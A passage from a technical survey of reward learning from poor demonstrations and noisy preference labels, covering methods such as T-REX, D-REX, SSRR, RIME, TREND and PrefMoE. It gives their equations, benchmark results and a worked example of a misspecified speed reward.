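El Asri and colleagues' comparison with IRL suggested that scores are worth collecting when demonstrators often act badly. Several later methods fit neural networks to rankings or ratings of poor behaviour, and an agent trained on the learned reward often outperforms every example. The network learns what makes some poor examples better than others, and the agent usually improves by taking those differences further. The approach fails when good behaviour depends on something that the poor examples never show.

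### Two rewards that agree on every poor drive

Suppose a vehicle drives along a road at a constant speed of v km/h. Its true reward per step is v up to 30 km/h and 60 − v above that, where the driver starts to lose control. The recorded drives have speeds of 10, 15 and 20 km/h, and the judge scores them perfectly.

The rule "reward equals speed" reproduces all these scores and rankings exactly, as the true reward does. An agent trained on this rule drives as fast as the vehicle allows. With a top speed of 35, it earns 25 per step, more than the best recorded drive, but with a top speed of 80 it earns −20, less than the slowest drive.

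More scores for drives below 30 km/h would not help, because the two rewards agree there. One score for a drive at 50 km/h would distinguish them, since the true reward is 10 and the rule predicts 50. The true reward depends on a feature, the speed in excess of 30 km/h, that is zero in every recorded drive. The designer of a linear model has a list of its features and can check which ones the data leave out, but a neural network constructs its own features, so its designer has no such list to check.

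### T-REX: learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. Its input is a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best, and it does not need to know which actions the demonstrator took. It works as follows:

1. Pick two trajectories at random and cut a segment from each.
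2. Feed every observation to a neural network that outputs a reward, and add up the rewards in each segment.
3. Adjust the network with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory as the preferred one.
4. After thousands of such pairs, fix the reward function and train an agent on it.

Some segment labels are wrong because a poor drive can contain a good stretch, but a dozen ranked trajectories yield thousands of training pairs. The ranking also removes a weakness of IRL. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but it cannot rank one trajectory above another.

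Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on simulated robots whose task was to run forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from early stages of an agent's training. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best of nine demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, while the T-REX agent covered 46.9 and an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. Hopper, a one-legged robot, improved from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 achieved with the true reward. T-REX failed on the better of two sets of demonstrations for Ant, a four-legged robot, where the distance fell from 54.6 to 7.3. The agents also received the simulator's standard penalty for large joint forces, so T-REX did not have to learn that part of the reward.

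The second test used eight Atari video games, with screen images as input and 12 demonstrations per game. Brown and colleagues hid the score display from the network. They also repeated the test with rankings from crowdworkers. Six workers watched and judged each pair of demonstrations, and the majority answer became the label. The table gives the average game score from the best of three training runs.

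| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowdworkers' ranking | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

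With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games out of eight, but it inferred the goal less often than that suggests. In Q\*bert the learned reward predicted the true scores of better games poorly, and the agent succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones. In Hero, which combines a maze with several objectives, the agent scored no points.

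The crowdworkers' rankings led to better play than the demonstrator's in five games. The accuracy of the rankings does not predict which five. Play surpassed the demonstrator's in Beam Rider, where 37% of the labels were wrong, but not in Pong, where 20% were wrong. Which pairs the workers ranked incorrectly probably matters as much as how many.

Brown and colleagues also introduced controlled errors by repeatedly swapping neighbours in the correctly ordered list of nine Hopper demonstrations. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs (five or six of 36) were in the wrong order. These errors are mild because swapping neighbours mostly misorders trajectories of similar quality, whereas reversing random pairs would sometimes place the worst trajectory above the best.

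Demonstrations can be ranked without a person. When Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them, HalfCheetah covered a distance of 51.4, compared with 46.9 using the true ranking, and Hopper covered 10.7, compared with 15.1.

### D-REX: making a ranking by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a ranking altogether. Their method, D-REX, starts from unranked demonstrations:

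1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, a technique called behavioural cloning.
2. Run this policy many times, replacing each action by a random one with probability ε, for several values of ε between 0 and 1.
3. Rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
4. Run T-REX on this ranking.

The idea is that whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably good, and whatever becomes more common is probably bad. Anything equally common at every noise level probably does not affect the reward.

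Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which the final agent must beat the demonstrator. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1. Let $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ be the largest difference between the true and learned rewards in any state, and let $\epsilon_\Phi$ be the largest difference between the feature expectations of the optimal policy and those of the agent. The agent beats the demonstrator if

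$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D) > \epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where J(π\*) is the optimal policy's expected return and J(𝒟) is the average return of the demonstrations. The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. The right side limits the agent's shortfall, by the same kind of argument as the bounds in the theory section, with the reward error counted once for each of the two policies. If the agent is exactly optimal for the learned reward, $\epsilon_\Phi$ can be dropped.

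In the speed example with γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 300 and the three drives average 150, so the demonstrator's shortfall is 150. The table shows the condition, without $\epsilon_\Phi$, for an agent trained on "reward equals speed".

| Top speed | Largest reward error | Guaranteed limit on agent's shortfall | Agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 80 | 280 |
| 35 | 10 | 200 | 250 |
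| 80 | 100 | 2,000 | −200 |

Only the first row meets the condition. The agent in the second row also beats the demonstrator, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. It is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is bad, because there is more room for improvement. Nobody can check the condition from the data, since the largest error may be in a state that no trajectory visits. All three rows have zero error on the recorded drives.

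Brown and colleagues also show that rankings narrow down the possible rewards quickly. If each comparison rules out a random half of the remaining weight vectors, seven comparisons eliminate 99% of them by volume. With many features, however, the remaining vectors can still differ widely. A ball with 1% of the original volume has 40% of the original radius in five dimensions and 95% in a hundred. Comparisons among similar, poor trajectories are also far from random, and they may leave the weights unconstrained in some directions.

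D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, using one demonstration for each robot and ten for each Atari game. HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973. Hopper's rose from 1,168 to 2,072, but with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL, an existing imitation method, did better at 2,700. Pong was again the exception, and its score fell from 14 to −9.5. The Q\*bert agent reached 22,544 by exploiting a known loophole in the game.

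Noise tends to end a game sooner, so D-REX might have learned only to reward staying alive. To check, Brown and colleagues trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX did better in every game except Pong, so it usually learned more than a reward for survival.

Random actions can show what a demonstrator does on purpose, but not whether doing it is a good idea. Suppose a driver always cuts a corner across the grass. Adding noise to the copied policy makes it cut the corner less reliably, so D-REX would tend to reward driving on that grass. IRL has the same problem with repeated mistakes.

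### SSRR: how much worse does the noise make it?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a different fault in D-REX. It uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

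$$-\ln\sigma(r_1-r_2)-\ln\sigma(r_2-r_3),$$

where σ is the logistic function. It is smallest when the two gaps are equal, so r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. If r₁ is 10 and r₃ is 0, the loss pulls r₂ towards 5, whether the middle trajectory had 50% noise or only 1%.

The theorem treats r₂ as a free number, whereas a real network must compute all the returns from one reward function. The data can therefore weaken this effect, though they don't remove it.

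To see what the relationship really looks like, Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Performance often stays high at first, then drops steeply and levels off. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers,

$$s(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0,$$

explained 99.6% of the variation in true performance on average, against 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. Here η is the amount of noise.

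Their method, SSRR, uses this curve to generate scores:

1. Learn a first policy and a first reward from the poor demonstrations with AIRL, an IRL method that trains a policy against a classifier.
2. Add different amounts of noise to the policy and estimate each trajectory's return with the first reward.
3. Fit the curve s(η) to these estimates, which smooths out their errors.
4. Fit a new reward function so that the total predicted reward of each trajectory is as close as possible to s(η), in squared error.
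5. Train an agent on the new reward.

The fourth step is score regression, using scores from the curve instead of a human judge. Chen and colleagues also add noise during the AIRL stage to make the first reward more reliable for noisy trajectories.

The final agents scored well above the demonstrations:

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
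| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, Chen and colleagues fitted five reward functions and trained the agent on the one that correlated best with the true reward. Someone without access to the true reward could not make that choice, so these figures are probably optimistic.

The curve also accounts for only part of the improvement. On Hopper, SSRR's reward had a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward, compared with −0.02 for D-REX. When D-REX used SSRR's noisy trajectories, its correlation rose to 0.88, so most of the difference came from the trajectories. On Ant, the same change lowered D-REX's correlation from 0.62 to 0.20, compared with 0.97 for SSRR.

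With a real robot arm, SSRR learned a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. On successful strokes, the ball came back 32% faster than in the demonstrations. The stroke succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL.

SSRR still has to extrapolate. Its highest score, s(0), belongs to the policy that imitates the demonstrator, so any better behavior lies beyond the range of the scores. The agent's reward for that behavior depends only on the form of the reward function.

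Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, also point out that noise is a crude way to produce bad behaviour, because its effect depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment and it produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. They degraded trajectories more systematically, and their learned rewards correlated with the true reward at least as well as SSRR's. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for fixing the reward before training the agent, because the agent can then reach states that are not in the demonstrations.

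*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the noise test but has a language model write candidate reward functions, as code, from a description of the task. It ranks them by the average of two proportions: the share of recorded trajectories that score no higher than an expert's, and the share of noisy copies of the expert's trajectory that score lower than the original. The language model then revises the best candidate, and the cycle repeats. On a standard set of benchmarks, PROF matched or beat recent alternatives on many datasets. A written description can mention things that are absent from the data, such as the danger of driving too fast. But the method needs one expert trajectory, and its ranking penalises a reward function that rates any recorded trajectory well above the expert's.

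### Weighting demonstrations by confidence

People can also judge which parts of a demonstration are good. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses confidence scores, each giving the probability that a single state and action came from an optimal policy. Wu and colleagues consider these scores easier to give than an estimate of the total reward, but they did not test this on people.

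Their methods build on GAIL, which trains a policy and a classifier D together. The classifier tries to tell the agent's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the agent earns more reward the more its behaviour looks like the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator is bad, so is the agent. The remedy is to give each demonstrated pair x a weight proportional to its confidence r(x):

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\ln D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{demos}}\Big[\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\ln\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big],$$

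where α is the average confidence. With exact confidences, the weighted demonstrations have the same distribution as optimal ones.

Only some of the pairs have confidence scores, and Wu and colleagues offer two ways to use the rest. The first, 2IWIL, trains a model to predict the missing scores and then applies the weighted objective to all the data. The second, IC-GAIL, skips the prediction and trains the agent so that its behaviour, mixed with the non-optimal part of the data, matches the demonstrations as a whole. The match is perfect only if the agent's behaviour equals the optimal part.

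In the tests, a third of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and the rest from two weaker ones. A scripted teacher gave confidence scores for 20% of the pairs. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the optimal one, weighting only the scored pairs gave results of about 0.2 for a simulated walker and at least 0.4 in the other tasks. Adding the unscored pairs improved the results considerably, and IC-GAIL came close to 1 in four tasks, although it learned more slowly than 2IWIL.

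Wu and colleagues then added normally distributed errors to the confidences in the Ant task, and both methods were robust. This is partly because confidence enters the objective only as a multiplier, so independent errors that average zero leave the objective's expected value unchanged. Errors from a cautious rater would be a harder test. Suppose good and bad actions are equally common and have true confidences of 0.9 and 0.1. If the rater reports 0.7 and 0.3, the bad actions' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 30%, and more data will not correct it.

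These methods are designed to recover the best behaviour in the data and have no mechanism for going beyond it. In these tests, a third of the data was already optimal.

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2021) replaces the confidence scores with a ranking of a few trajectories. Its algorithm, CAIL, gives every state–action pair an adjustable weight. In each iteration, it makes a trial update of the imitation model with the current weights, then changes the weights in the direction that would have made the updated model agree better with the ranking. It then makes the actual update with the new weights.

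Because the weights apply to single actions, CAIL can combine one driver's good start with another's good finish, and Zhang and colleagues report that it learned successful policies even without optimal demonstrations. Their theorem proves a convergence rate for the gradient of the ranking loss. That gradient can also vanish at a poor solution, so the proof does not guarantee convergence to the best weights, although they describe it that way. The theorem also requires the imitation loss and the ranking loss to pull the model in similar directions. A later variant, WGAIL, uses no human labels and calculates the weights from the classifier and the agent's current policy, according to *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023).

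### Matching a distribution of rewards

An expert might find it easier to summarise a set of demonstrations than to judge them one by one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles* (Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets, 2020) uses an expert's histogram of how often the demonstrations are in states with high, medium or low reward. A more general version also counts future rewards. The algorithm adjusts a neural reward function until its histogram for the same demonstrations is close to the expert's. The measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the bars of one histogram to turn it into the other.

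A histogram does not show which states have which rewards. If half of the recorded squares are road and half are trees, a histogram with half its values at 10 and half at −10 fits a reward that favours trees just as well as one that favours road. Haug and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss, one for 10 to 50 ordered pairs of trajectories and one for fewer than ten trajectories with known returns. With the same pairs but no histogram, the learned reward was clearly less accurate.

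They tested tolerance to error by multiplying each return by a random factor with mean 1 before building the histogram. Small errors did little harm, but larger ones made the learned reward less accurate. All the histograms came from the true reward, so we still don't know how well people can draw them.

One of their experiments directly tests extrapolation, using the task of landing a simulated spacecraft. Most of the reward depends on speed, position, angle and fuel use, with a bonus of 100 points for landing and switching off the engines. With demonstrations from 100 policies of low to medium quality, the agent learned to fly to the landing area and hover above it. Some of its trajectories were better than any demonstration but received mediocre values from the learned reward. Haug and colleagues then added three trajectories from a near-optimal policy, which increased the data from 20,000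 time steps to 21,000. The new learned reward correlated much better with the true one, and the agent landed.

Hovering and landing are much alike until the last few seconds, and poor pilots rarely get that far. A few good examples supplied information that many poor ones had not. This was only one comparison on one task, but it has the same structure as the speed example, where a single score at 50 km/h would have been enough.

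### Using poor data without extrapolating from it

Very bad behaviour is easy to produce, and it can save human effort even if the agent never imitates it. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) present a method called Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP). They collect 50,000 steps from a random policy, label every one with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model on these labels by minimising the squared error. They also give the agent the same data and let it practise briefly, so that its behaviour changes before anyone gives feedback and raters don't waste time on more random behaviour.

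Some of the labels are wrong, because a random policy occasionally does something useful. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small, since the true rewards were close to the minimum. Moderately good demonstrations would have true rewards further from the minimum, so the method suits only data that are bad throughout.

They added SDP to four preference-based algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks, with a scripted teacher. SDP significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never significantly worsened either. Chance alone would produce about two significant results. SDP also brought significant gains with numerical scores in place of preferences. The pseudo-labels set only the low end of the reward scale, so the raters still have to supply the high end.

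It is also possible to avoid learning a reward function. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), Shah, Agadakos and colleagues start from the theory that people settle for behaviour they find acceptable instead of looking for the best. Their method, MinSubFI, describes a trajectory by cost features, such as a spacecraft's distance from the landing pad and its rate of rotation. It trains the agent to have a lower cost than the demonstration on every feature, by a margin. The loss for trajectory τ against demonstration τ′ is

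$$\sum_k\max\{0,\;\alpha_k\,[f_k(\tau)-f_k(\tau')]+1\},$$

where f_k is the total of cost feature k and 1/α_k is the required margin. Suppose the demonstrator lands 0.3 from the centre with a rotation of 0.2, and both margins are 0.1. An agent that lands at 0.1 with a rotation of 0.05 has a loss of zero. If its rotation were 0.15, it would still be better than the demonstrator but would have a loss of 0.5.

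A trajectory with zero loss is better than the demonstrator's under every cost function that gives these features non-negative weights, so the method does not need to know how the demonstrator weighs them. In simulations, the method often produced such trajectories, while existing imitation methods rarely did. The method's true returns were also competitive.

The guarantee depends on having the right features and knowing that less of each is better. In the speed example, a designer who treated slowness as something to reduce would get the same reckless driver as before. Shah and colleagues can learn the features from annotated demonstrations, but learning them without annotations remains an open problem.

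## Simulations with corrupted labels: neural reward models in continuous control

Score regression on five terrain features still worked when a score could be off by as much as the return itself. Neural reward models trained on preferences are more sensitive to label errors. In simulated robot tasks, reversing 10% of the labels can halve the agent's return. Several methods recover much of the lost return when the reversed labels are chosen at random, but they are less reliable when the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of pairs.

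### The standard test

Most of these experiments have the same design. A simulated robot starts with no knowledge of its task. At intervals, a scripted teacher compares pairs of short segments of the robot's behaviour and labels the one with the higher true return as preferred. The experimenter reverses a chosen share of these labels, and a neural reward model learns from the resulting set with the Bradley–Terry loss. The robot trains on the predicted rewards, and the experimenter measures how much true reward it obtains.

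*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this design into a benchmark. In two of its tasks, a two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged robot (Quadruped) must walk. In the other two, a robot arm must press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The reward model receives measurements of the robot's own state instead of camera images.

Their strongest baseline is PEBBLE, an algorithm on which most later methods build:

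1. Before any feedback, the agent earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first segments are then varied enough to be worth comparing.
2. The teacher labels a batch of pairs, usually those on which three copies of the reward model disagree most, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far.
3. PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step with the new model, so the agent can keep learning from old experience.

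The benchmark has six scripted teachers, each with at most one departure from perfect judgement:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher true return |
| Stoc | Chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong label 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a segment (the last ten of 50 steps count for about two thirds) |
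| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns are close |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both returns are low |

Lee and colleagues found that agents often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, the two that can give wrong labels at random. In later runs in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the damage varied widely between tasks. Reversing 10% of labels reduced PEBBLE's return on Quadruped from 620 to 292, out of a maximum of about 1,000, but reduced its success rate on Button Press only from 100% to 93%.

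Ties and skipped questions did not cause the same harm. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues got better results with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the Oracle. A tie gives the reward model evidence that two returns are close, which a forced choice cannot do. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to predict each label with 95% confidence instead of 100%. It made little difference, which is unsurprising because smoothing is the same as the biased "conservative" loss described earlier.

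A scripted teacher is a convenient but imperfect substitute for a person. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), several existing methods did better with scripted teachers than with real people on some easy tasks, and the paper warns that tests with scripted teachers can mislead. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also concludes that scripted and human labels are not interchangeable.

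### RIME: keep, set aside or reverse

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. Let P be the probability that the current reward model gives to a recorded label. The loss for that label is −ln P, which is high if the label contradicts the model. At every update of the reward model, RIME sorts the labels as follows:

- If the loss is below a lower threshold, it trains on the label.
- If the loss is above 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.9, which means that P is below one in a thousand, it reverses the label and trains on that.
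- It leaves out all other labels until the next update.

The lower threshold depends on ρ, the largest loss of any correct label. If the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%, ρ is at most −ln 0.9 = 0.105. A reversed label then has a probability of at most 10% and a loss of at least 2.3, so any threshold between 0.105 and 2.3 separates all the correct labels from the reversed ones. In general, the loss of a reversed label is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), or about −ln ρ + ρ/2. Cheng and colleagues use this bound as the threshold, estimating ρ from the labels that passed the previous check. They also add a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, which makes the filter lenient at first and stricter later.

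The argument assumes much of what the filter is supposed to achieve. If the model gives even one correct label a probability below 50%, the two ranges can overlap and no threshold is sure to separate them. With 30% of labels reversed, the threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. On Button Press, the filter therefore kept little more than the labels the model already predicted.

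A filter like this needs a sensible model from the start, so RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus before the first labels arrive. On Walker with 30% of labels reversed, the full method had a return of 741. The return was 457 without this warm start, 492 without the lower threshold, and 693 without the reversal rule.

The table compares RIME with plain PEBBLE for a fixed number of labels. The values are returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the other two.

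| Task | Labels | Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| | | RIME | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| | | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

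The filter makes a large difference at 20% corruption, but at 30% it does not help on Quadruped or Hammer, at least with this many labels. Filtering discards labels, so it works best when there are plenty of them. With twice as many labels, RIME's results at 30% rose to 741 on Walker, 301 on Quadruped and 80% on Button Press, while PEBBLE's success on Button Press reached only 22%.

Extra labels help less when more than about 40% of them are reversed. With 45% reversed on Walker, ten times as many labels raised RIME's return from 164 to 313. The return was 217 with the same larger number of labels and half of them reversed, which leaves them with no information. The small gain is mainly due to the labels rather than RIME, because a label that is wrong at random 45% of the time contains only 0.7% as much information as a reliable one.

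Simpler remedies also recover part of the loss. Cheng and colleagues tried several with 30% of labels reversed:

| Method | Walker (return) | Button Press (success) |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| with label smoothing | 425 | 28% |
| with absolute-error loss | 453 | 71% |
| dropping the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 74% |
| RIME | 741 | 80% |

The absolute-error loss is proportional to the Soft-TAC loss with α = 1/2, so its good result on Button Press supports the theory that such losses tolerate flipped labels. The loss hardly helped on Walker, however. The settings of the method that drops labels were somewhat favorable, since its upper limit of 30% happened to equal the true error rate.

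### TREND: models that select labels for one another

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it misjudges a pair, it discards a correct label or keeps a wrong one. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward models that select data for one another. In each batch, the first model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss, and the second model trains on those. The second selects labels for the third, and the third for the first. The models start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

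Each selection keeps a fixed 60% of the labels. This equals the share of correct labels when 40% are wrong, but when only 20% are wrong, it leaves out at least a quarter of the correct labels.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The agent first learns to copy them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. During later training, the share of expert steps in each batch falls from half to a quarter, and the agent keeps learning to copy the expert's actions on those steps.

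Huang and colleagues tested their method, TREND, on three robot-arm tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels reversed. Success rates reached 90% even with 40% reversed. At that noise level, TREND beat baselines that had the same demonstrations by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer, so the demonstrations alone do not explain its success. On Button Press, selecting labels in a circle helped considerably even without demonstrations, and adding one improved the result further.

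Huang and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that can compare images, and found that up to 40% of its labels were wrong. On Drawer Open, TREND improved the success rate by more than 40 points over the baselines. However, TREND requires at least one good demonstration of the task, which learning from judgements was supposed to make unnecessary.

### PrefMoE: several reward functions instead of a filter

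RIME and TREND treat a high loss as a sign of error. When many people provide the labels, it may instead reflect different standards. One rater might care most about speed and another about a steady gait. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, fit four reward functions, called experts, together with a small network called a router. The router looks at a whole segment σ and gives each expert k a weight $g_k(\sigma)$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The reward at step t is

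$$\hat r_t(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^{\,k}(\sigma).$$

This is soft routing, because every expert contributes to every reward. A penalty discourages the router from using some experts much more than others on average. Without the penalty, one expert came to dominate within 1,000 passes through the data.

Yuan and colleagues trained the reward models on preferences from 100 crowdworkers and trained the agents on recorded data. They also reversed a share of the labels, on top of any mistakes the crowdworkers had made. The table gives average scores on six running and walking tasks, where 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

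| Reward model | No added flips | 30% added flips | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefMoE, four experts | 84 | 74 | 88% |
| Same network, one expert | 77 | 57 | 74% |
| RIME, adapted to recorded data | 67 | 60 | 89% |

Using several experts made the network much more robust, although RIME's filter preserved an equally large share of RIME's lower score. Much of PrefMoE's lead over RIME comes from its architecture, which takes recent history into account, whereas the adapted RIME scores each step in isolation.

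On three of five robot-arm tasks, the adapted RIME did two or three points worse than a similar model with no filter. The labels there came from only ten people and were mostly consistent. Yuan and colleagues think the filter mistook hard-to-judge pairs, which are informative, for errors and removed them.

With ten crowdworkers, four experts were no better than one on the running and walking tasks, but they gained an advantage as the number of crowdworkers rose to 100. This is partly consistent with the idea that the experts capture different standards. However, the router's input does not identify who gave a label, so PrefMoE makes a single prediction for a pair even if two people disagree about it. It can therefore represent standards that vary between kinds of behaviour but not between raters.

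### Learning from unreliable scores

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask for a score from 0 to 10 for each whole episode and turn the scores into preferences. This yields a lot of training data, since 400 scores make 79,800 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, and one bad score affects 399 of them.

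To allow for unreliable scores, the method adjusts the label smoothing to the gap between them. For scores $s_i > s_j$, the model's target probability for preferring trajectory i is

$$1-\frac{1}{2\,(s_i-s_j+2)^2}.$$

The target is 99.5% if the scores are eight points apart and 94% if they are one point apart. Liu and colleagues write that the target approaches 50% for similar scores, but with their constant of 2 it can't fall below 87.5%. A half-point difference, which could easily be an error, still gets a target of 92%. The method also favours high-scoring trajectories when it picks pairs for training, so that the reward model learns what distinguishes them from the rest.

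The scripted teacher converted true returns to the 0–10 scale, added normally distributed errors with a variance of 0.4 or 0.8, and rounded to half points. Judging by the reported rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.65, these errors put roughly 10% and 18% of pairs in the wrong order. They are milder than random flips of the same share of pairs, as were the neighbour swaps in the T-REX test.

At the lower noise level, adaptive smoothing did better than constant smoothing or none on both HalfCheetah and Button Press. At the higher level, it still did better on Button Press but was no better than unsmoothed labels on HalfCheetah. Choosing high-scoring trajectories helped more clearly, and it beat choosing the pairs the model was most uncertain about, a strategy that had worked well for PEBBLE. Uncertain pairs are often close in quality, and noisy scores are most likely to put close pairs in the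 wrong order.

The method also matched or beat PEBBLE with less than a third as many answers. The reduction in human effort is smaller than that, because scoring an episode requires watching 300 steps, while comparing two segments requires watching 100. In a small trial with people, the method learned Button Press from about 300 scores. The raters could see four earlier episodes with their scores, and could revise those scores.

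### Errors that depend on the pair

Most of these tests reversed labels uniformly at random. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested RIME against eight patterns of feature-dependent error, each concentrating the reversed labels in certain pairs. They used three locomotion tasks, with 1,000 labels for Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped, and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. The table shows RIME's average return over five runs with 30% of the labels reversed.

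| Pairs that receive the wrong labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair (uniform) | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar segments, by raw measurements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar segments, by a neural network's encoding | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Segments with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with close predicted returns | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar raw measurements and close predictions | 369 | 295 | 156 |
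| Similar encodings and close predictions | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Different joint forces and close predictions | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Pairs chosen to evade RIME's filter | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Many of these differences could be chance, because the standard deviation between runs was often above 100, but the drop on HalfCheetah from 473 to 182 is too large to be explained by chance. At 40%, the same pattern of close predictions reduced the return to 2, compared with 309 under uniform errors.

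At 30% noise, all eight error patterns were more harmful than uniform errors on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but only two were on Walker. Across the three tasks, the patterns led to lower returns than uniform errors in 20 of 24 comparisons at 10% noise, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. The pattern that combined joint forces and close predictions had an advantage, because Li and colleagues tried several weightings and reported a different one for each task and noise level.

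Methods without a filter sometimes did better. On HalfCheetah, with 30% of labels reversed on pairs with close predictions, PEBBLE had a return of 322 and RUNE, a variant that explores where the reward model is uncertain, had 413. Under uniform errors, PEBBLE (466), RUNE (456) and RIME (473) were almost equal.

Li and colleagues write that RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME does better than this in their tables of average returns, which cover 32 combinations of error pattern and noise level. It has the highest average in 6 combinations on HalfCheetah, 16 on Walker and 23 on Quadruped. With close-prediction errors at 30%, it also beat PEBBLE and RUNE on both Walker and Quadruped. The filter is therefore often useful, but the HalfCheetah results show that it can also do serious harm, and it is hard to predict which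 will happen.

### Why a filter can fail on close pairs

RIME detects wrong labels by their conflict with the model's predictions. If the model gives the better of two segments a 99% chance of winning, a reversed label has a loss of 4.6 and the filter removes it. But if that chance is only 55%, the loss is 0.8, which is below the threshold of 0.97 that RIME reached on Walker, so the filter keeps the label. A stricter threshold could remove it, but would also remove correct labels whenever the model gave the worse segment a slightly higher chance.

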